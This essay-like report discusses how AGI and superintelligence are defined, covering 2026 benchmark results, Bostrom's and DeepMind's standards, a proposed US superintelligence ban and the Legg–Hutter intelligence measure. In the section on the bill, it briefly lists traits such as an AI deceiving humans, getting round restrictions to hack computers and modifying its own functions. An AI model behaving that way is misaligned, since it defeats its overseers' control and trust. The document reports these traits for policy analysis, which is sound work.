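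Many reports misleadingly compare Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% scored by its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The Next Web points out that Sol's score came from the standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on that harness, which is still a huge improvement, especially as GPT-5.5 had scored 0.43% earlier in the year, according to ARC Prize. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 also cleared every level with a harness built by Nvidia, although it had scored only 30.2% without it.

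### Can several models be one general intelligence?

If a model and its harness can count as one system, perhaps several models can too. An unreleased OpenAI model discovered the proof about fluid flow, a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. Astra checked the result. The AGI Society warns against crediting Astra with abilities that belong to several systems, but it does something similar in its own table, where it relies on evidence from earlier GPT models for Turing's imitation game, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation.

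Even when a test uses a single model, that model can differ from the one customers use. Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, came from a version without the usual safeguards. The version OpenAI released refuses to do such work.

Marcus and Brundage say ten completely separate systems should not win the bet, but allow some tailoring to each task, since people also need to study and practise. This seems right, though it does not specify how closely connected the parts of a system must be.

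One way to decide whether the AI systems of 2026 are AGI is to look at whether a person or software coordinates them. Suppose a company has one model that understands contracts and another that does calculations, and a customer wants to know whether an invoice follows the pricing formula in a contract. If the customer has to find the formula with one model and copy it into the other, the customer is supplying part of the general intelligence. If software chooses the models, passes the formula between them and checks the answer, the combination can do the whole task by itself. It can reasonably be called one system even though its parts are specialised. The human brain also has specialised parts, and Musser notes that people who lose their language after brain damage can still do mathematics and play chess.

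To work as one mind, models must share what they learn as well as coordinate. The contract model and the calculating model are not yet doing this if the first learns about a change in the law but the second keeps using the old tax rate. OpenAI seems to want the more unified kind of system, since Brockman told Stratechery that the company aims to build "one AGI, one system". But a collection of models is not one system in this sense if its users cannot access one of them.

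### The answer under each definition

Depending on the definition, AGI arrived years ago, has partly arrived or is still some way off.

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as outperforming people at most economically valuable work, and the published results do not establish that Astra does. It scored less than half on AutomationBench. Even a much higher score would not have established this, because OpenAI's tables compare Astra with other models and not with people who do the work. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* points out that one of OpenAI's own tests of economic work was missing from the launch. Artificial Analysis found that Astra did worse than Sol on a test that gives more weight to economically important tasks.

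If AGI is defined by a cognitive profile, whether the systems of 2026 qualify depends largely on memory. GPT-5, the latest model for which Hendrycks and colleagues published scores, got zero for storing new memories. In Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, Astra can keep notes during a long job and search earlier parts of its work. If that counts as memory, Astra may have filled the most serious gap in GPT-5's profile. If it is only a workaround, which Hendrycks and colleagues call a "contortion", Astra falls short of their definition, however well it does in mathematics.

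The case that Astra is AGI is strongest under Chollet's definition, which is about learning efficiency. With OpenAI's harness, Astra needed fewer actions than the typical person on 96% of the ARC-AGI-3 levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient. Yet it does not claim that Astra is AGI. It defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. The ARC-AGI-3 games are small, with fixed rules and definite goals.

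Chollet's definition also takes into account what a system learned beforehand, so Astra does not qualify as an efficient learner just because it needs few actions in a new game. Joscha Bach, one of the early AGI researchers, told Musser that a truly intelligent system should not have to read the entire internet.

Under the "Levels of AGI" grid, Astra is at least at Level 1, as the chatbots of 2023 already were. It is plausibly at Level 2, which requires matching the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks, but the published tests cover too few of those tasks to prove it. Shane Legg's "Minimal AGI" requires less skill but allows fewer gaps, since the system must be able to do the cognitive tasks that people can typically do. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales doubts that Astra can, and told Information Age he was sure there were trivial things an eight-year-old could do that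 Astra couldn't.

The loosest standard requires breadth but not much skill. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that AGI had already arrived, because language models could do things that nobody had directly trained them to do. That was three years before Brockman and Huang said AGI had arrived.

### Disputes that evidence could settle

Much of the dispute would continue even if everyone accepted every score. Agüera y Arcas would still call Astra general because of its breadth, and Demis Hassabis, who uses a stricter definition, could still say it lacks some human abilities. Rebecca Johnson, an expert on AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, described this to Information Age as "a philosophy-of-science problem masquerading as a benchmark problem". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term", although he also said it was "sort of"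 here. Walsh replied that the term is relevant to a company that needs to raise money.

At least three of the disagreements, however, are about facts. The first is whether current systems can keep learning. Brockman thinks it matters little whether a system stores what it learns in the model itself or in written notes, as long as it adapts to its users. He says notes have worked far better than anyone had reason to expect. He may be right about the definition, but how much a system can learn from notes is still an empirical question.

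Some knowledge is easy to write down, such as a customer's address or the reason a repair failed. Skills may be harder to record, just as nobody learns to play the violin by taking notes. Notes can also become a hindrance. Brockman says the instructions OpenAI carefully wrote for its earlier models now make Astra perform worse. A good test would be to give a system an unfamiliar job for six months and see whether it improved as much as a new employee.

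The second factual question is how reliable the systems are over long tasks. If a system gets each step right 99% of the time and never notices its mistakes, it will complete a task of 100 steps without error only about 37% of the time:

$$0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$$

Real systems can sometimes find and correct their errors, so the true figure could be much higher. Marcus calls the robustness of Astra's abilities "THE key question", and expects Astra to do best where a computer can check the answers. The rate at which it presents false statements as facts was 4.2% on OpenAI's internal test and 51% on a knowledge test by Artificial Analysis, which suggests that the rate depends heavily on the questions asked.

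The third is physical work. Most of the tests barely cover it, and Marcus and Brundage left it out of their bet. In November 2026 Artificial Analysis reported a test in which language models controlled a simulated humanoid robot. GPT-6.2 Astra did best, succeeding in 61 of 100 attempts at ten tasks. This is impressive for a model of its kind, but a person who failed 39% of the time at simple physical tasks would struggle to keep most manual jobs. The result matters a great deal if AGI means doing most valuable jobs, but very little if it means having the abilities of a human mind.

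### When experts expect AGI

Unlike Brockman and Huang, Hassabis has not said that AGI is here, though he has said that humanity is "standing in the foothills of the singularity", according to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here*. In October 2026 the Free Press Journal reported that he expected AGI within two to three years. He has proposed testing for AGI by training a system only on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it can derive Einstein's general theory of relativity.

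The news site Digg reported that on 25 November Legg put the chance of reaching Minimal AGI, his less demanding standard, before 2028 at more than 50%, with a provisional estimate of 65%. So he evidently did not think that any system had already reached it.

Legg's forecast is more optimistic than that of Adam Khoja, who gives a 50% chance of a nearly complete score in Hendrycks and colleagues' framework by the end of 2028. But Legg and Khoja may not disagree about how fast AI is improving, since they are predicting different things. Marcus and Brundage's bet has the same deadline as Legg's forecast, but it is also about something different. A machine could do everything that people can typically do without being able to write a prizewinning book or make a great scientific discovery, so Legg could be right and Brundage could still lose.

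## What counts as superintelligence

A superintelligence is far beyond humans in virtually all domains, so a machine could do everything that people typically can and still be far from superintelligent. Definitions differ on whether a superintelligence has to outperform any one person, the best person in each field, or thousands of experts working together.

### Which humans must it beat?

In 1965, I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". He used this definition to argue that such a machine could design even better machines.

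Good compares the machine with one person at a time, but that person can be anyone, so the machine must far surpass the best person in every intellectual field, including the world champion at chess and the best diagnostician at medical diagnosis. A machine that was second best in the world at every intellectual activity would not be ultraintelligent. Nobody could come close to its range, but someone would beat it at each activity.

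Genewein and colleagues say that even a system that only matches human experts, if it does so across a broad set of tasks, would arguably be a form of superintelligence, between AGI and ASI as they use the terms. This is reasonable, since no person is an expert in everything.

Good's definition is also strict because it says "all", so a machine that outdid everyone at everything except telling jokes would not meet it. That machine could still meet the definition in Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which requires an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans" in almost every field that matters to people.

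Neither definition clearly requires a machine to beat people who work together. Designing an airliner takes thousands of engineers, and none of them could do it alone in a lifetime. A machine might be a much better engineer than any of them and still take longer than the whole group. Whether it "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans" at designing airliners depends on whether "humans" means individual engineers or the group.

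### Speed, collective and quality superintelligence

Bostrom's book describes three forms that a superintelligence could take. A *speed* superintelligence can do everything a human mind can, but much faster. His main example is a detailed simulation of a human brain, running on fast hardware. If it ran 10,000 times faster than the original, it could do ten years of thinking in about nine hours:

$$\frac{10 \times 365.25 \times 24 \text{ hours}}{10{,}000} \approx 8.8 \text{ hours}$$

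To such a mind, the physical world would seem extremely slow. A cup takes about 0.4 seconds to fall from a table to the floor, and that fall would seem to last more than an hour.

Bostrom points out that neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, while a modern processor runs about two billion cycles a second, ten million times as many. A simulated brain would not think ten million times faster, though, because the processor would need many cycles to imitate each neuron.

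Speed alone may not satisfy Good's definition. A sped-up simulation of an average accountant's brain could learn medicine and several languages within a day, but it might not discover the theory of relativity even with the equivalent of a thousand years to think.

A *collective* superintelligence consists of many lesser minds that together far outperform any existing intelligence across many general domains. An example would be a million AI programs, each about as capable as a good engineer, that could together plan a country's railways, hospitals and power grid in a week. Large groups do best at work that divides easily into parts. They have less of an advantage when the work depends on a single insight or style, as great poetry does.

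A collective superintelligence has to outperform any *existing* intelligence, so whether a system counts as one depends on the date. Bostrom remarks that today's humanity might come close to qualifying by the standards of the Pleistocene, when people lived in small bands of hunter-gatherers.

A *quality* superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter. For instance, it might see how thousands of genes affect one another as easily as a person recognises a face. Bostrom compares its advantage over humans to humans' advantage over elephants, dolphins and chimpanzees.

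The comparison does show that time and numbers cannot make up for every difference between minds, since no number of chimpanzees, however long they had, would work out how the planets move. Bostrom also points to differences among people. Someone with amusia, for example, may be brilliant in other ways but unable to recognise a tune. All humans may lack some abilities that another kind of mind could have, and may find them as hard to imagine as a person with amusia finds melody.

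But the gap between humans and other animals is partly collective, not just a matter of quality. In 2007 the psychologist Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave the same tests to chimpanzees and to children aged two and a half. The children were much better at learning from others, but only about as good as the chimpanzees at tasks about space, quantities and causes. Adults are far ahead of chimpanzees at such tasks, partly because they have spent years learning what earlier generations discovered. An astronomer, for example, depends on mathematics, instruments and records that many thousands of people built up over centuries.

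The analogy also ignores people's ability to understand explanations. A chimpanzee cannot follow an algebra proof however well it is explained, while people can often follow ideas they would never have had. In November 2026 an AI system proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which concerns how far quantum computers can outpace ordinary ones. Scott Aaronson, one of the two computer scientists who posed it, wrote that human experts had gone through the proof and understood it. The gap between the system and those experts was therefore quite unlike the gap between the experts and chimpanzees. Bostrom's quality superintelligence would presumably have some ideas that no human could follow, and nobody knows whether such ideas exist.

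### DeepMind's bar

*From AGI to ASI*, which Genewein and colleagues first published in June 2026 and later revised, requires a superintelligence to outperform large groups of human experts. This standard is higher than Good's and higher than Level 5 of Morris and colleagues' grid, which requires a system to outperform every human individually.

To make this more concrete, they compare an ASI with a hypothetical group of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts, about as many as work in a whole research field or a large corporation. The group spends ten years on a single problem, using the technology, textbooks and other cultural resources of 2010. An ASI would reliably do better, in perhaps a tenth of the time or less.

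The experts may organise themselves in whatever way works best. If the task is to write a sonnet, the group could have its best poet write it, and the ASI would have to write a better one.

This standard is high enough that a speed superintelligence could fail it. Even 20,000 experts would do a combined 200,000 years of work in a decade. A mind running 10,000 times faster than a person would do 10,000 years of thinking in the one year it is allowed, a twentieth of that total. Years of work are a crude measure, though. One mind that thought for 10,000 years might notice connections that thousands of specialists would miss, but it might also spend most of that time on the wrong approach.

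The experts have to use the technology of 2010 because people become more capable as their tools improve. A chess program easily beats a grandmaster, but it has no such advantage over a grandmaster who may consult the same program. If people could always use the latest AI, each improvement in AI would also raise the standard it had to meet. The experts could even match a superintelligence at any task by building one and giving it the task. Genewein and colleagues think that ten years would not be enough to build one with the technology of 2010. By 2020, the best language models could write fluent paragraphs but were nowhere near superintelligent, which supports this view.

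Another possible definition of ASI, called "human obsolescence", is a system that performs virtually the same alone as it does together with a large group of humans. This definition doesn't require choosing a cutoff date for the humans' technology, because they can use any technology they like.

Genewein and colleagues give two reasons for rejecting this standard. One is that it might be much higher, because people could still contribute something long after a system had outperformed every research field on Earth. A system that cured most diseases by itself but did slightly better with doctors' advice would not qualify.

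Their other reason is that the name wrongly suggests that people would no longer have any role. Even if they could add nothing to the system's thinking, somebody would still have to use it to produce things people find worthwhile. An ASI might design better houses than any architect, but a family would still have to decide whether it wanted a bigger kitchen or a bigger garden.

### AlphaFold and the proofs of 2026

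AlphaFold is too narrow to be an ASI, but it might meet DeepMind's standard within its one domain, the shapes of proteins. In 2022, DeepMind released AlphaFold's predictions for about 200 million proteins. Experimenters had determined roughly 200,000 protein structures in the previous half century. Predictions are less reliable than measurements, but tens of thousands of experts using laboratory methods from 2010 could not have produced anything comparable in ten years.

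They could, however, have tried to build AlphaFold. A fairly small team at DeepMind had a highly accurate version working by the end of 2020, ten years after the date in the contest. The team used chips that other companies had developed since 2010, but a group of tens of thousands might have managed without them. AlphaFold easily meets the standard if the experts can use only tools that already existed in 2010, but perhaps not if they can invent new ones.

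The mathematical results of 2026 are a harder test, because mathematics seems to require more general reasoning than predicting the shapes of proteins. Genewein and colleagues mention several, including a proof that the equations of fluid flow can break down in a finite time when an outside force acts on the fluid, and hundreds of manuscripts that OpenAI's models produced in one batch. They also mention the proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which the proof-checking program Lean has verified. The Quantum Insider reported that the system found this proof on the third day of a run.

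These systems solved problems that mathematicians had tried and failed to solve. This does not show that they can outperform a group like the one in DeepMind's contest, because no such group has ever worked on a problem in pure mathematics. Even a famous problem may have only a few dozen people working on it seriously at any time, most of whom also teach and work on other things. Nobody knows what 20,000 coordinated mathematicians could do in ten years if they worked only on one problem.

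DeepMind's standard also requires an ASI to outperform the experts *reliably*. A list of solved problems doesn't show reliability, because it leaves out the problems that the same systems failed to solve. The headlines would be the same for a system that solved three famous problems out of three and one that solved three out of three hundred, although the first would be much more reliable.

An AI system that could reliably beat any group of mathematicians at any mathematical problem would still not be a superintelligence, because mathematics is only one field. Mathematics also suits AI unusually well, because a computer can check whether a proof is correct, so a system can test its own work millions of times. There is no comparable way to check a novel or a peace treaty.

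How close such a system seems to superintelligence depends on how one counts domains. A purely mathematical system could look very broad if algebra, geometry, number theory and twenty other branches of mathematics are listed separately, but narrow if mathematics is a single entry alongside fields such as medicine, law, teaching and music. People should agree on the list before they know what the system is good at, so that its strengths don't influence their choice.

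Counting domains also treats them as equally important, although some abilities matter in many fields. A system that was superhuman at everything except composing music might reasonably qualify under "virtually all domains". Failing to understand what people want would be a much more serious gap, because the system would also be a poor doctor, teacher and negotiator. Bostrom's 1998 definition included social skills.

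### The advantages of digital minds

Genewein and colleagues think AI is unlikely to stop improving at about the human level, partly because digital systems have advantages over brains that grow as computers become more powerful. They list six:

- **Input and output.** Today's language models can already take in several books in a few seconds.
- **Thinking speed.** Faster hardware speeds up a chain of reasoning, and more hardware lets a system explore many chains at once.
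- **Memory.** A system could have a company's entire records in mind while it answered a question about one invoice.
- **Moving between computers.** A program can transfer to a faster or more efficient machine, perhaps even while it is running.
- **Copying.** A copy has the original's memories as well as its code. If a hospital had a system with ten years' experience, it could have a thousand equally experienced ones the next day.
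- **Sharing experience.** When one copy learns to repair an unfamiliar engine, it can pass on what it has learned to all the others.

Genewein and colleagues caution that a shared record of what another agent did may not be enough to learn how to make good decisions. Someone who sees only a video of a mechanic tightening a bolt, for example, may not be able to tell whether that fixed the engine. Copies of the same program can partly avoid this problem by directly sharing the changes that learning makes to their internal settings.

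Most of the six advantages would help produce a speed superintelligence or a collective one. None of them guarantees a quality superintelligence, although a much larger working memory might come close. A person can think about only a few things at once, and a mind that could consider a thousand might notice patterns that nobody could find by looking at a few at a time.

The machine learning researcher Neil Lawrence argues that the speed of digital communication could be a disadvantage. People take in and express information much more slowly than their brains process it. They therefore have to reduce what they know to simple concepts and build detailed mental models of other people so that a few words are enough. A machine that can send another machine a million measurements has less need for a concept that summarises them. Genewein and colleagues reply that models trained on human writing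 seem to acquire many human concepts, though the researchers are unsure whether this fully solves the problem.

### The limits that would remain

A superintelligence could not know or do everything, partly because of physical limits. A signal travelling at the speed of light needs about 0.07 seconds to reach the other side of the Earth. A person would hardly notice this delay, but to a mind running 10,000 times faster it would feel like eleven minutes. A very fast superintelligence spread around the world could therefore have trouble thinking as a single mind.

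Experiments would often be a more serious constraint, because many processes can't be sped up. Doctors who want to know whether a drug prevents heart attacks over five years have to wait five years, unless they can simulate the human body accurately enough. If a project takes people ten years, half of it spent thinking and half waiting for experiments, a mind that thought 10,000 times faster would finish the thinking in about four hours, but the project would still take five years. This is also a problem for DeepMind's standard, because even an extremely intelligent system could not finish this project in a tenth of the time unless it found a way to use fewer or shorter experiments.

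Building things takes time, energy and materials too, and some arrangements of matter may be impossible to make. A superintelligence would also not know anything it could not measure precisely enough. Even for a very intelligent forecaster, tiny errors in measuring today's weather grow into large errors in next month's forecast.

Other limits are mathematical. For some kinds of problem, every known method can require an enormous number of steps in the worst case. A salesman visiting 70 towns has more possible routes than the observable universe has atoms, so even a superintelligence could not find the shortest one by checking them all. But Genewein and colleagues note that approximate solutions are often good enough and need far less computation. Delivery companies, for example, find decent routes every day. Logic also sets limits that no amount of computation can remove. Alan Turing proved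 in 1936 that no program can correctly determine, for every possible program, whether it will eventually stop or run forever.

These limits are well understood but don't help much in predicting what a superintelligence could do in practice. Genewein and colleagues point out that the limits do not settle whether it could cure ageing or simulate an entire human brain.

### Definitions in politics

Politicians sometimes use the word "superintelligence" loosely. In September 2026, President Donald Trump said he would use it for AI in general because "artificial" makes it "sound fake", according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). That usage would include systems that can do only one task, such as chess computers.

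People who want to ban superintelligence need a narrower meaning. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on the dangers of AI, published a Statement on Superintelligence. Its signatories include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI. The statement calls for a ban until scientists broadly agree that superintelligence will be developed safely and under control, and until the plan has "strong public buy-in", as quoted in *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026), a summary of a bill on data centres.

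The statement describes superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". This is close to Bostrom's definition and has the same ambiguity. Outperforming all humans could mean outperforming each of them, as a chess program does, or all of them working together. A petition can leave this open because its purpose is to show that many people are worried, but a criminal law needs to be more exact.

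Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. An earlier summary of the bill from Sanders's office gave two ways for a system to count as superintelligent. One was to "match or exceed" human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks". A system that only matches people in this way is an AGI by most definitions, so a ban based on the summary would also have covered AGI.

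Reports on the bill itself, about three weeks later, describe a slightly higher standard. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) describes a system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks. This is still far below Bostrom's standard, because a system could meet it by beating people narrowly in only 60% of domains. If "human" means an average person and most of the domains are academic subjects, the best models of 2026 might already qualify.

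The summary also covered any system that people could "easily" modify to meet the standard. This could matter a lot, because a different harness can greatly change a model's performance, as it did for Astra and Claude Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3.

The other way for a system to count as superintelligent is to be able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. This criterion concerns how dangerous a system is rather than how intelligent it is. A system brilliant at designing viruses and manipulating people might destroy humanity even if it was poor at mathematics and law. Bostrom would not call such a system a superintelligence, but legislators would understandably want to ban it.

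The bill also bans systems with any one of six "precursor" traits, which it defines as characteristics that "could lead to" superintelligence. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), an article critical of the bill, and Roll Call between them report five of the traits:

- automating or greatly accelerating AI research
- getting round restrictions to hack into computers
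- helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons
- deceiving humans
- modifying its own functions.

None of these traits amounts to superintelligence. A poker program that bluffs deceives humans in a sense, although it can only play poker. The list is meant to stop developers well before they build a superintelligence, which is sensible if a superintelligence would be too powerful to control once it existed. But it means the bill would ban many systems that aren't superintelligent.

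Reason argues that the ban would cover today's leading models. The sponsors supported this reading when they announced the bill, saying that existing models "can automate research to build smarter AI" and can hack into computers. The evidence on research is less clear than their statement suggests. METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier rate on well-specified tasks, and that most of the acceleration came from using AI in research. It is unclear whether a court would decide that this was "greatly" accelerating research.

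The bill's temporary pause on advanced AI uses a much simpler test. As Stan explains, it would apply to systems trained with at least $10^{25}$ computing operations, until a new federal department was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Developers can estimate this number before training, so they would know in advance whether the pause applied to them. But the number measures the computing used to train a system rather than its capability. Genewein and colleagues estimate that AI methods become about three times as efficient each year. If that continued for four years, developers could match a system that took $10^{25}$ operations with about one eightieth as many, and the pause would not apply to the new system.

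## Whether intelligence can be measured on one scale

Calling superintelligence a higher level than AGI assumes that both can be placed on one scale of intelligence. People can be ranked on one scale by height, because for any two people, either one is taller or they are equally tall. Cities are harder to rank by quality of life, because one may have better schools and another better weather, and sensible people can disagree about which is better overall. Intelligence could be like height or like quality of life in this respect.

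The best-known attempt to treat intelligence like height is a formula that Shane Legg and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter published in 2007.

### The Legg–Hutter score

In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) describe intelligence as an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An agent is anything that makes choices, such as a program, an animal or a person. An environment is whatever the agent deals with, such as a game or a job. At each step the agent receives an observation and a reward, and then acts. Its goal is to collect as much reward as possible.

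In one example, a player guesses how many heads will come up when someone tosses two coins. With fair coins, the best strategy is to guess one head every time, which wins half the rounds. If the coins are biased, a player who notices can switch to a better guess, so even this simple game can test learning.

The formula adds up an agent's results in every possible environment of this kind:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi$$

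- $\Upsilon(\pi)$ is the intelligence score of the agent $\pi$.
- $\mu$ is an environment, and $E$ is the set of all computable environments, meaning those that a computer program could simulate. The total reward available in each is at most 1.
- $V_\mu^\pi$ is the total reward that the agent collects in the environment on average. If perfect guessing in the coin game earned 1, always guessing one head would earn 0.5.
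- $K(\mu)$ is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes the environment. This is called its Kolmogorov complexity. A trillion zeros in a row have a low complexity because a very short program can print them, while a trillion random digits almost certainly have a high one.
- $2^{-K(\mu)}$ is the environment's weight, which halves with every extra bit.

Legg and Hutter give simple environments more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Most people would continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, but the rule $2k^4 - 20k^3 + 70k^2 - 98k + 48$ also produces those four numbers, followed by 58. Legg and Hutter think 10 is the intelligent choice, and their weights favour agents that make such choices.

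Deep Blue would get a very low score, because it could only play chess. A crude program that usually repeats whatever has earned the most reward so far would do better, since it would have some success in a huge number of environments.

Nobody knows what a person would score on this scale. Legg and Hutter suggest that the score might not be high compared with some learning algorithms, because much of the brain specialises in processing information from the human senses. Most definitions of AGI refer to human ability, so this uncertainty makes it hard to place AGI on the scale. Genewein and colleagues treat the score as evidence that intelligence is a continuum running from AGI through ASI to a theoretical maximum, but they say they do not use it literally, and they do not specify where AGI or ASI begins.

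### AIXI, the agent with the highest score

The theoretical maximum is AIXI, an imaginary agent that Hutter introduced in 2000. AIXI treats every computable environment as a possible description of the world, with simpler ones more probable. After each observation, it raises the probability of environments that predicted what was observed well and lowers the probability of the others. It then considers every course of action and takes the one with the highest expected reward.

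AIXI does best on average, but not in every environment. Legg and Hutter imagine a game in which a questioner points to twenty $10 notes, one at a time, and asks "Yes or No?" Answering "yes" wins the note. After twelve rounds any intelligent player would keep saying "yes", but in the thirteenth round the questioner shoots anyone who does. A less intelligent player who hadn't noticed the pattern might say "no" by luck and survive.

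Nobody can build AIXI, because no program can calculate $K$ for every environment. However long one waits, a shorter program that is still running might eventually give the right output. Programs can approximate AIXI, but Genewein and colleagues say that brute-force versions need rapidly growing amounts of computing for each modest improvement. They also point out that AIXI is a method of learning. It is therefore fairer to compare AIXI with the method used to train an AI model, or to compare the trained model with an AIXI that has already seen the same data.

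### How a different description can reverse a ranking

The ranking depends on giving environments unequal weights. If every possible sequence of coin tosses counted equally, then for each sequence in which a player guessed the next toss correctly, there would be another, identical up to that point, in which the same guess was wrong. All players would therefore have the same average score. Critics have used a similar theorem to argue that universal intelligence is impossible. Legg and Hutter correctly reply that the theorem does not apply to their score because their weights are unequal, but this makes the choice of weights crucial.

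Some researchers object to basing that choice on simplicity. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports measuring decisions across many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. In *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019), Samuel Alexander objects that the score is biased towards agents that do well in simple environments. If one environment takes 100 more bits to describe than another, it counts about 10³⁰ times less. An agent's ability to run a hospital would therefore have almost no direct effect on the score, although people care far more about that ability than about most simple puzzles.

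Another problem, even if simplicity is the right basis, is that a program's length depends on the language it is written in. A game of chess takes far fewer instructions in a language with a built-in command for setting up a chessboard than in one without.

Suppose there are only three environments, with complexities of 1, 2 and 3 bits. A specialist gets the full reward in the first and nothing in the others, while a generalist gets half the reward in each.

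| Environment | Complexity | Weight | Specialist's reward | Generalist's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| B | 2 | 1/4 | 0 | 0.5 |
| C | 3 | 1/8 | 0 | 0.5 |
| **Score** | | | **0.5** | **0.4375** |

The specialist wins, but describing the same environments in another language, in which A takes 3 bits and C takes 1, lowers its score to 0.125. The generalist's score stays at 0.4375, so the generalist now wins, even though neither the agents nor the environments have changed.

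The choice of language can change the winner, even though translating from one language to another adds at most a fixed number of bits, however long the program is. Mathematicians usually consider this difference harmless, because ten extra bits hardly matter in a million-bit program. But ten extra bits divide an environment's weight by 1,024, and a difference of two bits was enough to change the winner in the example above.

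Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that for any agent a computer could run, even one that does nothing, some language gives it a score as close as you like to the maximum. The proof uses strange languages. One could, for example, give 99.9% of the weight to an environment in which waiting at the first step earns the full reward and doing anything else earns none, and spread the other 0.1% over all environments in the usual way. An agent that always waits would then score at least 0.999, while a brilliant agent that starts by looking around would score at most 0.001.

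Even AIXI's score depends on the choice of language. It gets the highest score if the same language determines both its initial beliefs and the weights in the test, but its score can be close to the minimum if a different language determines its beliefs. Leike and Hutter conclude that Legg–Hutter intelligence is "entirely subjective".

### Choosing the language

Allowing only simple, natural languages does not solve the problem, because judging whether a language is simple requires another language in which to describe it. Legg and Hutter suggested limiting the language's complexity in 2007, when they admitted that changing the language could change how agents rank. Requiring a short translation to and from some ordinary language is not enough either. The strange language above passes that test, because its one favoured environment is easy to describe and programs for all the others need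 only about ten extra bits.

Samuel Rathmanner and Hutter give another reply in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011). They argue that the language affects predictions only when there is little data. If a predictor begins with all of scientific knowledge, its predictions will be almost the same in any language.

This is convincing for prediction but less so for action. A weather forecaster sees tomorrow's weather whether or not the forecast was right. Someone who believes that all mushrooms are deadly never eats one, and so never discovers that some are safe. Leike and Hutter show that AIXI can get stuck in the same way, never taking the actions that would correct its beliefs. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes that making it explore more helps. However, an agent that tries everything will also try actions that are fatal.

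The effect of the language may also be modest in practice. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) made a working version of the score that used random programs in an eight-symbol language as environments. Minor changes to the language did not substantially alter the results, but Legg and Veness expected larger changes to matter for agents of limited ability. For example, a language built around lists would favour agents that are good with lists.

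The newest reply is to give up on neutrality and choose a language for its relevance to people. *Artificiality's First Exam* (Hernández-Orallo, 2026) does this with small language models. Its test measures difficulty with a kind of complexity related to the one in the Legg–Hutter score, though it does not calculate that score. The system taking the test sees the start of a sequence, such as H, H, L, B, B, C, N, O, F, N (the first letters of the chemical elements' symbols), and must give the next five terms. The difficulty depends on how improbable the best hint is under the small model and how much text that model has to generate to reach the answer. "Chemical elements" is an easy hint for a model trained on human writing, but explaining chemistry in a bare programming language would take an enormous program.

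Hernández-Orallo tested twelve models, using three different small models to set the difficulty. These are some of the results, showing the difficulty in bits at which a model's estimated success rate falls to two thirds:

| Model tested | Difficulty set by Qwen3-14B | Set by Qwen3-8B | Set by Phi-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 129 | 194 | 125 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 119 | 176 | 128 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 116 | 167 | 130 |
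| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 69 | 88 | 59 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 59 | 89 | 71 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 8 | 21 | 7 |

The top three models are far ahead of the next two in every column, and those two are far ahead of the last. But the order of the top three with Qwen3-14B is reversed with Phi-4, and Haiku and Flash-Lite also change places. Some of these changes may be due to chance, since the three versions of the test had only 51, 32 and 38 questions. They are also consistent with the choice of language affecting the order of models with similar scores but not of those far apart.

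With Qwen3-14B, the results also correlate fairly well (0.76) with a general index of AI ability from the research group Epoch AI. But the questions are all sequences in English, mostly about Western culture, so the test covers a small part of what people mean by intelligence.

### Many kinds of intelligence

Some critics think that adding up different abilities is a mistake, whichever language is chosen. The technology writer Kevin Kelly argues in *The AI Cargo Cult* (2017) that intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" is meaningless. He challenges readers to rank eight animals, among them a squirrel, an octopus and a gorilla, from least to most intelligent. A squirrel can remember where it buried thousands of acorns, which no human could do, but it is hopeless at most things humans do well.

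*Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard, 2025) uses the term "pluralism" for the view that intelligence can't be measured on one scale. Its main example is the desert ant, which finds its way home by tracking how far and in which directions it has walked. This works very well in a desert without landmarks but would work badly in a forest. A defender of a single scale can say that ants and humans are solving the same problem, finding a route, in different ways. Pluralists reply that only a human observer would call it the same problem.

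The Legg–Hutter score can account for the ant by giving it full credit for the desert and little for anywhere else. Pluralists object to adding the two results together. But Oldenburg and colleagues acknowledge that pluralism has a drawback. If every way of thinking that suits its surroundings counts as equally intelligent, then every surviving species is intelligent and the word no longer distinguishes between them.

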